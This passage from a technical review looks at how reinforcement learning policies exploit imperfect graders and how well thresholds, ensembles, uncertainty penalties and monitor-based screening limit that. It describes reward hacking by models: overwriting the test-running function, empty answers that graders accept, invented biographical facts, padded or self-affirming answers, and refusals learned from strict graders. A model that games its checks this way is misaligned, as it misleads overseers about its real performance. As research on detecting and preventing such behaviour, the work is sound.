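The model did not assess each problem separately, so a policy that learns to give vague answers to hard problems might likewise start giving them to easy ones. But a policy has to discover by trial and error what makes its grader abstain, while any model can already write "I don't know".

Scoring abstentions like rejections removes this incentive. Whenever the grader accepts another response in the group, the policy has a reason to avoid responses on which the grader abstains. But the policy also learns to avoid good work that the grader cannot follow, such as an unusual but valid proof.

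Dropping unscored responses is harder to classify, because it doesn't directly push them up or down. But when rejected responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. In the simplest case, where training adjusts a separate score for each kind of response, the unscored share grows whenever the grader rejects more responses than it accepts. Counting abstentions in the average weakens this effect. In the row for this method in the table above, the advantages add up to +1 instead of zero, so the scored responses gain probability as a group and the unscored ones lose some.

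### Evidence from truncated responses

Developers already face a version of this problem when they cap the length of responses, because a response that hits the cap before reaching an answer leaves nothing to grade. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares three of the treatments in the table on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with groups of sixteen responses and a cap of about 8,000 tokens. At the start of the team's main training run with this cap, about 40% of responses were cut off.

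The report breaks accuracy into two factors:

overall accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy of those that finish

When cut-off responses scored zero, training quickly raised the first factor, but the second fell sharply at first. When the algorithm dropped cut-off responses, the second factor kept rising, but the share of cut-off responses also rose steadily and overall training accuracy declined. The Skywork team calls this "a form of reward hacking". Counting cut-off responses in the average without training on them gave results between the other two, which fits the arithmetic.

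Accuracy on finished responses can rise while overall accuracy falls. Suppose 60% of responses finish and half of those are right, so overall accuracy is 30%. If training raises the accuracy of finished responses to 60% but only 40% now finish, overall accuracy drops to 24%. A developer who tracked only the finished responses, the ones the grader scores, would see an improvement. Anyone training with an abstaining grader should therefore track how often it abstains.

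Dropping the cut-off responses had no lasting benefit either. All three models were equally accurate when tested with a cap of 32,000 tokens, which few responses reach. The team chose to score cut-off responses as zero, partly because this taught the model to use fewer tokens.

Other results mostly agree. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that setting the advantage of cut-off responses to zero made responses grow faster toward the length limit. Performance on coding problems rose quickly and then fell. Training was more stable when they exempted only a random share of the cut-off responses that were not repetitive. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, also reports longer responses when cut-off responses are exempted, although the exemption sometimes improved accuracy on tasks that need short or medium-length reasoning.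 In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a model trained with a penalty for cut-off responses wrote more concisely and performed better than one trained without it, particularly on coding.

The case against the penalty is that it punishes good reasoning for being long. *DAPO* (2025) warns that badly chosen rewards for cut-off responses add noise and can seriously disrupt training. As a compromise, it uses a length-dependent penalty that discourages very long responses without treating every cut-off one as a failure.

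A policy can get its response cut off by continuing to write, so truncation is probably easier to exploit than a grader's uncertainty. These experiments show that a policy can drift toward responses that escape grading, but not how quickly that would happen with a grader that abstains on difficult content.

### Shrinking the influence of doubtful scores

An algorithm can weight each response's update by how reliable its score is, instead of applying the update in full or not at all. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this for reward models that give numerical scores. In its example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. One of four responses is short and useful, and the reward model gives it 8. Another is long and full of bold text and repeated buzzwords, and it gets 20. The group average is 9, so GRPO gives the padded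 response an advantage of +1.66 and the useful one −0.15. Training then discourages the useful response because the padded one's unreliable score raised the average.

The method has four steps.

1. **Predict a range.** The reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward instead of one number. For the 90% quantile, the training loss charges 0.9 per point when the prediction is too low and 0.1 per point when it is too high, so the best prediction is one that the true reward stays below 90% of the time. The median serves as the score. Neighbouring quantiles divide the scale into intervals that are equally likely to contain the true reward.

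2. **Calibrate the range.** The developer takes responses with known ratings that the reward model did not train on. For each one, they count how many neighbouring intervals it takes to cover the true rating, always using the shortest block of a given number. With 99 such responses and a target of 90%, they sort the counts and take the 90th. If it is 8, every new response gets the shortest block of eight intervals as its range. This is a form of conformal prediction, a general way of building ranges that contain the truth at a chosen rate.

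3. **Turn width into noise.** The algorithm divides the width of each range by 1.645 and treats the result as the standard deviation of the error in the score. For a bell-shaped error, a 90% range is about 3.29 standard deviations wide, so this formula doubles the noise and makes the method more cautious than its own assumption requires.

4. **Reweight the advantages.** Let N be the noise variance of one response, and let S be the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance, or zero if that is negative, plus a tiny constant. The new advantage is

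A = [S / (S + N)] × (r − μ) / √S

The factor in square brackets is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very unreliable one. In the example, the padded response should have a wide range, so it should have little influence.

However, μ is still the average of all four scores, so the useful response stays below it. The reported advantages imply a group variance of about 44. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for three of the responses and 10 for the padded one. Then the average noise variance is 25.75 and S is about 18. The padded response's advantage falls from +1.66 to +0.40, but the useful response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the formula divides by a smaller spread. Training therefore discourages the useful response slightly more than before. Excluding the padded response from the average would fix this, because the other three scores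 average 5.3 and the useful response's score of 8 would get a positive advantage.

The weighting also shrinks negative advantages, so a bad response with a low score and a wide range receives only a small part of its penalty. Cut-off responses similarly avoided a penalty when the Skywork team dropped them. A policy that often writes bad responses could therefore benefit from making them hard to judge.

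Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three sets of rated responses. Each method selected the half of the test responses it was most confident about, and they measured R², the share of the variation in ratings that its scores explained:

| Dataset | Random half | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
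| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The new method found reliable scores more often than its rivals, though by a small margin on the first two datasets. These tests evaluated a reward model on fixed responses. The paper says in its abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but it reports no reinforcement learning runs and leaves wider tests of that kind to future work.

### A guarantee for a policy that stands still

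The calibrated range provably contains the true rating at least 90% of the time if the new response and the calibration responses are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new response's count is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the sorted counts, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90.

Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because the policy changes in response to the scores. Suppose the ranges cover the true rating for 900 of 1,000 calibration responses, and the reward model badly overrates 50 of the remaining 100. These 50 share a feature, such as heavy formatting, and earn high rewards. If training makes such responses 40% of the policy's output, the ranges will cover the true rating at most 60% of the time. The reward model has not changed, and a new check on the old calibration data would still show 90% coverage.

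The guarantee also holds only on average over all responses. Pan and colleagues prove a second result for individual responses, but it requires an ever larger calibration set, predicted quantiles that approach the true ones, and independent samples from a single source. They acknowledge that a severe shift during training could make the ranges unreliable, and suggest recalibrating as training proceeds. Recalibrating would require new, trustworthy ratings of the current policy's responses, which the developer may not have.

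### Subtracting the uncertainty

A pessimistic reward lowers the score when the grader is uncertain, usually by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the estimated reward (a lower confidence bound). Unlike a reduced weight, this consistently trains the policy to avoid responses the grader cannot judge.

Many versions use an ensemble, a set of reward models that score the same response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways to combine the scores come from one formula:

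pessimistic reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

The average is over the ensemble's scores, and a smaller β makes the formula more cautious. The formula gives the lowest average score obtainable by shifting weight toward the harshest members, with a penalty of β for each unit of distortion. The result approaches the plain average as β grows and the lowest single score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

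Suppose eight of ten models give a response 10 and the other two give it 2. The plain average is 8.4 and the minimum is 2. With β = 10, the formula and the variance penalty both give 7.8. With β = 1, the formula gives 3.6 and the variance penalty gives 2.7. With β = 0.5, the formula gives 2.8, but the variance penalty gives −3.0, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw, but still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, where the full formula is hard to estimate. Even the variance estimate is rough for small ensembles, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

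The paper is theoretical and says that none of these rules help unless the spread of scores reflects how wrong they are likely to be. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, assumes this requirement holds, in the form that the average size of the reward error is below a limit that rises with the measured uncertainty. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward hacking incidents in small simulated grid worlds. But confident errors are large errors with little measured uncertainty, so the assumption rules out the most important case.

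Actual training runs show a delay in exploitation. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on requests to a chat assistant and compared its responses with GPT-4o's, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Before training, it won 14.6% of comparisons. With each reward, its win rate rose to a peak and then declined:

| Reward | Steps to the peak | Peak win rate |
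|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Average of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Lowest of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Average of five minus a variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| One model's estimate minus its uncertainty | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles postponed the decline by 40% but barely changed the peak. The last row shows the paper's own method. Its reward model predicts a distribution for each response and measures uncertainty by how much that distribution overlaps with those of other responses. This uncertainty was clearly higher on unfamiliar material, such as mathematics, legal questions and foreign languages, than on ordinary chat. The five-model ensemble was about equally uncertain on all of them, which may help explain why it added so little. When the team made the penalty five times larger, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

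Taking the grader's uncertainty into account can also reduce the risk of a bad run without raising the average reward. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model wherever the reward was uncertain. For each of seven pairs of policy and grader, they trained 80 policies with their method and 80 without it. In one pair, the method reduced the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model from 29% to 5%. The smallest improvement was from 29% to 24%. Average reward was about the same with and without the method.

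In six of the seven pairs, though, a language model supplied a range of scores, the training reward was a random number from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true score. The errors were random, and their exact size was available to the algorithm. A real grader that consistently scored long answers too high would be much harder to handle.

### Errors that every grader shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the members share some errors. Later work explains why and finds the same limit in newer training methods. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If J graders make errors with variance v, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

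v × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

With five graders and a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the variance only to 60% of v, and adding more graders can't bring it below 50%. In one of the paper's tests, four graders were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement between graders measures only the errors they don't share. If every grader adds 3 points for confident language, their scores look exactly as they would if the confident response were 3 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these two cases. A rule that abstains or subtracts reward when graders disagree therefore cannot detect an error they all make, and training can exploit that error freely.

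They also compared six ways of using five graders to pick the best of 32 solutions to grade-school math problems. Using all five was modestly better than using one, but no rule, including taking the minimum score or penalizing uncertainty, clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the solutions got only 3% right, so the test could have missed moderate differences. The paper's guarantees cover a search through a limited number of responses, not a policy that keeps changing in training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable result for averaging, but that result measures how close the averaged reward is to the true reward on the starting model's responses.

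Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math with a method similar to GRPO. The reward was the log probability that a language model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the policy graded its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. As training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and describe it as the only logical conclusion.

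They then averaged the rewards from four graders: the policy itself and three fixed models. Because the rewards are logarithms of probabilities, one low probability lowers the average considerably. If three graders give "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four gave it 29%. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found patterns of false reasoning to which most of the graders gave a high probability of "Yes", so the average penalised them too little.

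## Does training amplify the errors a grader makes with confidence?

Even a strict confidence threshold leaves some confident errors. Suppose the grader misgrades 2% of the responses above the threshold when training begins. That error rate would do little harm if it stayed at 2%, but nothing in the reward keeps it low.

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for it to grow. They track the hacked share, which is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong:

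q = H / (G + H)

As before, G is the probability of a correct response, and H is the probability of an incorrect response that the grader accepts. Their analysis holds the grader fixed and assumes that training moves the policy's parameters smoothly in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

Every response is either correct, an accepted error or rejected. For each of these groups, let s be the gradient of the log of the group's total probability, meaning the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. With N for the rejected group, the hacked share grows exactly when

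(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The second term, called hack bias, is never negative and is proportional to q, which causes the feedback loop described earlier.

The first term is called correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. In programming, a policy that learns what output format the tests expect may get better at writing real solutions but improve even more at hard-coding the answers. Leakage can also be negative. For example, a policy that learns to carry out long calculations probably gains more on correct solutions than on lucky guesses. If leakage is negative and greater in size than the hack bias, the hacked share falls. The gradients change as the policy changes, so this condition applies only to the current moment of training.

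The hacked share can grow even as the policy gives more correct responses. If G rises from 0.30 to 0.45 while H rises from 0.10 to 0.30, q increases from 25% to 40%. Moya and colleagues saw this in small simulated problems. When the hacked share started at 0.3, correctness first improved and then declined. When it started at 0.5, correctness declined throughout, and when it started at 0.1, correctness improved along with the reward.

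They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from examples that included equal numbers of correct responses and errors that the grader accepted. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. No confidence threshold would have helped, because a check of this kind involves no uncertainty.

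### One prompt and three responses

The simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses: a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one. Each has its own adjustable score, and its probability is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all three (a softmax policy). The average reward is G + H. Its derivative is

G × (1 − G − H) for the correct response's score

H × (1 − G − H) for the accepted error's score

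Training therefore raises each score in proportion to how often the policy already gives that response. The difference between the two scores equals log(H/G), and it changes at the rate

(1 − G − H) × (H − G)

This is positive when H is greater than G, or equivalently when q is above one half. The general condition gives the same answer, because here the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
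|---|---|---|
| Correct response, G | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Accepted error, H | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hacked share, q | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Rate of change of log(H/G) | −0.22 | +0.01 |

The grader makes the same mistake on both prompts, and the policy starts out equally likely to exploit it on each. Training increasingly favors the correct response on the easy prompt and the error on the hard prompt, where the change is slow at first because both responses are rare. If training continued indefinitely, whichever response was more likely at the start would take almost all the probability.

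This is an argument for withholding reward on hard prompts. Without reward, the policy in the example keeps giving the wrong answer 2% of the time instead of nearly always. The developer loses nothing on that prompt, since training would have eliminated the correct response. But if the two probabilities were reversed, with 0.02 for the correct response and 0.01 for the error, training would have taught the policy the right answer, and withholding reward prevents that. A developer who can't grade the prompt reliably can't tell which case applies.

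The threshold of one half applies to a comparison between two single responses, so mistakes scattered across many answers are less dangerous than one repeated mistake. If the 0.02 on the hard prompt were split evenly among ten wrong answers, each would start with a probability of 0.002 and become less likely relative to the correct response, which starts at 0.01. The hacked share would still start at 0.67 but would then fall.

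Experiments with real graders also show more exploitation on hard prompts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with four language models as graders. They first fine-tuned the Qwen model to give occasional empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", which some graders accept as correct. They then compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems. The original model had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. An empty answer took hold on the hard problems in seven pairs, and on the easy problems in none.

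The graders accepted the same share of empty answers, 14.7%, on hard and easy problems. The difference came from GRPO's comparison within each group. An accepted response gets an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 when most attempts fail, because it is far above the group's average, but only 0.7 to 0.8 when most succeed. A developer who drops hard problems because the grader is unreliable on them may therefore get some protection just because the remaining problems are easier for the policy. The runs stopped after 300 steps, so it is unclear how long this protection lasts. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources.

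### Errors that work on many prompts

In the three-response example, training on one prompt has no effect on any other. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a behavior that earns reward on easy prompts can also appear on hard ones that earn none. Suppose that training on easy prompts raises the score of a general-purpose trick by 3 everywhere, which multiplies its weight by about 20. The trick's probability on the hard prompt above would rise from 2% to 29% without any reward there.

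*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested how much amplification depends on how widely the grader repeats the same mistake. A very small model, with about 100,000 parameters, was trained on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer. The total number of errors stayed constant, but the number of problems sharing the same wrong answer varied from one to all 64.

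Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the probability on accepted answers was on wrong ones, for an average problem. With GRPO, that share fell by 10 percentage points when the grader accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, and rose by 66 points when it accepted the same wrong answer on all of them. The share switched from falling to rising when the grader accepted a wrong answer on about 27% of the problems. This threshold depended on the training method, and with the most cautious settings, the average increase was too small to distinguish from zero even when one wrong answer was accepted on every problem.

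Li and colleagues then gave each problem its own copy of the model. The number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered, so shared parameters were the cause. When problems share a model, the update after the grader accepts an answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others, and the update after a rejection makes it less likely. Either effect is stronger the more often the policy gives that answer on the graded problem. As a rough guide, a repeated error becomes more common if the grader's acceptance rate for it is higher than the policy's overall pass rate.

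Because the model uses the same parameters on every prompt, training therefore suppresses a trick that the grader catches on most training prompts and amplifies one that fools it on most of them. Restricting training to easy prompts helps if the grader catches the trick on those prompts, but not if the trick works on nearly all of them.

A confidence threshold could even cause training to spread a trick that it would otherwise suppress. Suppose the policy uses a trick 100 times and the grader accepts it 40 times. If the pass rate is 50%, the trick should become less common. Now suppose the grader is usually confident when it accepts the trick and unsure when it rejects it, so that a threshold discards 10 acceptances and 40 rejections. Acceptances then make up 30 of the remaining 50 verdicts, so the trick should spread if the pass rate is still 50%. Li and colleagues did not study filters,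 so this is only a prediction from their rule.

Their results also show why purity poorly predicts how much harm the remaining errors will do. They repaired a faulty grader in two ways that removed the same number of errors. One repair removed a wrong answer that worked on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that each worked on a single problem. The first left the policy 8 percentage points more accurate with small training steps and 38 points more accurate with larger ones.

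Consistency matters for the same reason. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes a test whose grader wrongly rewarded the word "python". The share of problems the policy solved on its first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the grader made this kind of mistake only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A policy that already passes more than 80% of the time loses reward by switching to a trick that works half the time. If a grader's confident errors are also its most consistent ones, a confidence threshold keeps the errors the policy would exploit while filtering out harmless ones.

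Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Under the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, two responses that earn the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other, so the hacked share on each prompt does not change. In the example above, it would stay at 0.67 on the hard prompt. But total acceptance still rises. With a weak penalty, the policy would end up giving an accepted response to that prompt nearly every time, and two thirds of those responses would be wrong. The penalty can also preserve errors that training would have removed. For wrong answers that worked on a single problem, a strong penalty lowered final accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% in Li and colleagues' experiment.

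### Weak and strong graders in rubric-based training

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of whether grading errors grow during training with realistic graders. They tracked the share of newly credited criteria that a stronger panel rejected. On medical questions, this share grew with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, but not with the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak grader and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one.

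This measure covers only the latest gains, whereas the hacked share, q, covers everything the grader accepts. The measure's rise could also partly reflect a shortage of genuine improvements late in training. But the weak grader's scores kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off, so the additional credit was increasingly undeserved. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in wrongly credited criteria as the 7-billion-parameter one.

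The team sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some of them, such as naming a drug but not its dose when the criterion required both. In 35%, the grader credited something the response didn't state. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three error types were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

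Training therefore produced more of the mistakes the graders already made, rather than new kinds. A grader that credits half-satisfied criteria will do so on many prompts, and Li and colleagues found amplification when errors recur across prompts in this way.

Even with the strong grader, training made answers less accurate, less concise and less relevant, though they covered more points. Strong models preferred the trained policy to the original model when they compared responses using the criteria, but preferred the original when they judged without the criteria. If the criteria omit qualities such as accuracy, concision and relevance, a grader can apply them correctly and confidently and still reward a worse response.

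### What happens when the grader becomes stricter

Yue and Vance directly varied how confident a grader had to be to accept an answer. The grader estimated the probability that each answer was correct and accepted only answers above a threshold. The policies answered short factual questions and earned 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". This design therefore treats doubtful answers as wrong instead of leaving them out.

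The table shows Llama-3.1-8B trained with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen grader. An error counts as learned if the grader accepts it and the policy gave a different answer before training. True reward uses correct verdicts and ranges from 0 to 100. The policy scored 80.7 before training.

| Threshold | Errors learned, per 100 training questions | Known answers withheld, per 100 new questions | True reward on new questions |
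|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.7 | 0.1 | 81.7 |
| 0.80 | 5.4 | 12.0 | 81.0 |
| 0.94 | 1.8 | 29.7 | 74.3 |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 41.4 | 69.0 |

With all four graders in the comparison, raising the threshold almost eliminated accepted errors, but the policy also stopped giving many correct answers it could produce. For a Qwen policy that could answer fewer questions correctly, the true reward rose from 65.5 to 70.4 at a moderately strict threshold, then fell to 66.9 at the strictest one.

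Training still favoured the few errors that remained. Yue and Vance looked at wrong answers that a policy had newly adopted on training questions. The policy's own grader accepted these answers more often than three other graders did, by 37 percentage points at the default threshold and still by 30 points at the strictest. The policies had adapted to their own grader's confident errors, but these were too few to do much damage.

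The "I don't know" option probably helped. When the grader became stricter, an unsure policy could get half the reward without answering, so it had less incentive to search for a wrong answer that would pass. A policy that has to write a program or a proof usually doesn't have this option. Factual questions also limit the wrong answers a policy can try, since it would plausibly give only a few names or dates.

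The learned errors came from answers the policy already gave sometimes. With the artificial grader that accepted 35% of wrong answers in no particular pattern, the researchers tracked wrong answers that the untrained policy had given in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts. These became the policy's final answer in 21–26% of cases if the grader accepted them, and in 0.5% if it rejected them. Repeating questions mattered more than training for longer. The share of wrong answers that the grader accepted rose by 12 percentage points when a question came up for the second time, and by a total of 24–28 points by the fifth. An extra 100 training steps without more repetition added at most 3 points.

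These errors were mostly confined to the questions on which the policy had learned them. On new questions, the preference for the policy's own grader was only 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the threshold. Errors about the form of an answer spread more. When a grader rewarded wrong answers for being long, about two thirds of the effect carried over to new questions. In one run without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence because its grader accepted it, much as one wrong answer had worked on all 64 multiplication problems.

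Wrong rejections spread even more readily, and a strict threshold produces many of them. The Qwen grader gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, which was too low for a 98% threshold. Yue and Vance changed only a grader's verdicts on the twelve known capitals of former states. The Llama policy refused 31% of new questions about such capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them. When the researchers prevented Llama policies trained with strict graders from saying "I don't know", the policies gave the right capital for about 95% of the former states they had refused, so they had not forgotten the answers. A majority vote of five graders did not help, because the graders doubted the same answers.

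The same team also tried training with no outside grader. They sampled 32 answers to each question before training and rewarded the policy for giving the most common one, provided at least 20 of the samples agreed. On average, this method scored within 0.2 points of training with the true answers, and the policies refused to answer only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals they knew. But the method also rewards the policy's own confident errors. In the one case where a policy was badly overconfident, the method scored 3.4 points below training with the true answers.

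### Confidence on the exploited answers

A threshold would offer less protection if training could raise the grader's confidence in wrong answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this on grade-school mathematics. The grader was a fixed language model that saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. Wang calibrated its probability of correctness on responses from before reinforcement learning and used that probability as the reward. For each pair of policy and grader, Wang also set a threshold that 80% of correct responses initially passed, and tracked how many wrong responses passed it:

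| Grader's parameters | Policy's parameters | Wrong responses above the threshold, at the start | In steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 16% | 47% |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 22% | 54% |

In one example, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter grader gave this solution a probability of 0.82. Across all twelve pairs of policy and grader, average accuracy on new problems never rose more than four percentage points above its starting level. So the graders became more confident in wrong answers, but the policies did not improve comparably.

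The grader and its calibration formula did not change, but the policies moved toward wrong answers that the grader rated as likely correct. However, the reward in these runs rose smoothly with the grader's confidence, so even a slight increase in confidence raised the reward for a wrong answer. With a threshold above 0.6, an answer rated 0.6 gets no more reward than one rated 0.2, and the policy has to produce an answer above the threshold by chance before training can reinforce it. That may slow exploitation, but Wang's experiments do not show by how much.

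Requiring several graders to agree is another way to keep only confident verdicts, and it has the same weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own judgements of its answers. The share of wrong answers that the original model accepted rose from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after, although it played no part in the reward. Zhou had the model answer without its usual written reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit. In settings where the model was already right more than 80% of the time, the gap between its judgements and the truth was much smaller.

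None of these studies directly tests whether a threshold shifts exploitation toward confident errors. The graders in the rubric study gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so we can't tell how many of the wrongly credited criteria would have passed a threshold. Wang measured confidence but did not use it to withhold reward. Yue and Vance varied the threshold, but they counted accepted errors at each run's own threshold. They do not report how many of the 9.7 errors per 100 questions at a threshold of 0.50 were rated above 0.98 by the grader.

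A direct test would train two policies on the same prompts, one with every verdict and the other only with verdicts above 0.98. Researchers would check both policies' responses against the truth and count the wrong ones that the grader rates above 0.98. If the second policy produced more of them, the threshold would have shifted exploitation into the range above 0.98. If it produced no more, and also made fewer errors below 0.98, the threshold would have prevented some exploitation. The true answers have to come from outside the training process because, as Moya and colleagues also prove, it is impossible to tell from a grader's verdicts alone which of the responses it accepted are wrong.

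## Does discarding suspected cheating stop a model from learning to cheat?

Developers who know what cheating would look like on a task can add a second grader that checks for it. They can then penalize flagged responses by subtracting points from their reward, or screen them out by removing them from the training batch. Screening is closer to withholding reward, because a removed response does not directly make anything more or less likely.

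Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two methods in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with GRPO and without written reasoning. They ran each setting ten times, using a different random seed each time to change the order of the training data.

### Three tasks with a loophole

Most of the experiments used programming problems from the website LeetCode. A solution earned 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The policy could cheat by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests, which the environment would then use. The researchers could always run the real tests, so they knew which solutions worked.

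They counted a run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct responses, or if correct responses fell below half their original rate. With no second grader, all ten runs were hacked. *Steering RL Training*, the same team's 2025 post on an earlier version of the task, reports that the model hacked or attempted to hack in only 0.09% of its responses before training.

In the second task, the policy answered patients' medical questions. It earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong response that agreed with the patient's suggested diagnosis. Half of those suggestions were wrong. In the third task, the policy wrote short biographies, and its reward combined scores for accuracy, detail and quality. Detail counted double, so the policy could gain by inventing facts. With no second grader, its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its accuracy score fell from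 0.23 to 0.11.

### Screening with perfect labels

In the coding task, Wong and colleagues first tested screening under the best possible conditions, using the real tests to label every response and removing every full hack before each update. Hacking still emerged in four of the ten runs.

The paper's explanation depends on its definition of a hack. A response counted as a full hack only if it replaced the tests and its solution failed the real ones. Screening therefore kept responses that replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution, and these earned full reward. It also kept failed attempts, where the solution did not pass even the policy's own tests. In the paper's example run, these two kinds came to make up most of the responses left after screening. The reward did not penalize replacing the tests, so the habit could spread through responses that did not count as full hacks.

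Removing the hacks can even make replacing the tests look useful. Suppose the policy writes sixteen solutions to one problem and replaces the tests in eight of them. Replacing the tests makes it no better or worse at programming, so each half has the same number of correct solutions, say three.

| | Correct | Wrong | Success rate after screening | Success rate with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
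| Left the tests alone | 3 | 5 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Replaced the tests | 3 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 8 |

Screening removes the five wrong solutions that replaced the tests but keeps the five wrong solutions that did not. Every remaining response that replaced the tests succeeded, so training favours replacing them. A penalty of 3 points instead gives the five hacks the same reward as ordinary wrong answers. Responses that replaced the tests then do as well on average as those that did not, so training favours neither.

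Once a policy commonly replaces the tests, its ordinary failures to solve problems become hacks. If it replaces the tests in 90% of its responses and solves 35% of the problems, up to 59% of its responses can be hacks, even though it was never rewarded for a full hack.

The earlier experiments, in *Steering RL Training*, showed an early stage of the same process. They used three seeds and ran for 200 training steps, half as many steps as in the later paper. With true labels, the hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Attempts to replace the tests grew during the screened runs, even as screening removed the full hacks. A developer who stopped there might have concluded that screening worked almost as well as penalties.

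### When the second grader makes mistakes

Outside an experiment, the second grader would not have the true labels, so Wong and colleagues tested two realistic alternatives. One was a probe trained on examples of deception and related behaviour from other tasks. The other was Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model, which they told about reward hacking in general but not about the loophole. On a collection of hacks and honest responses, the probe caught 51% of the hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the honest responses. The language model caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%. When either one was used to apply penalties, the model being trained still hacked in most runs.

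The team then tested whether the number of mistakes or their pattern was to blame. They simulated the second grader by flipping true labels at random until 90%, 70% or 50% were correct. The 90% and 70% versions suppressed hacking and preserved coding performance at least as well as the realistic graders.

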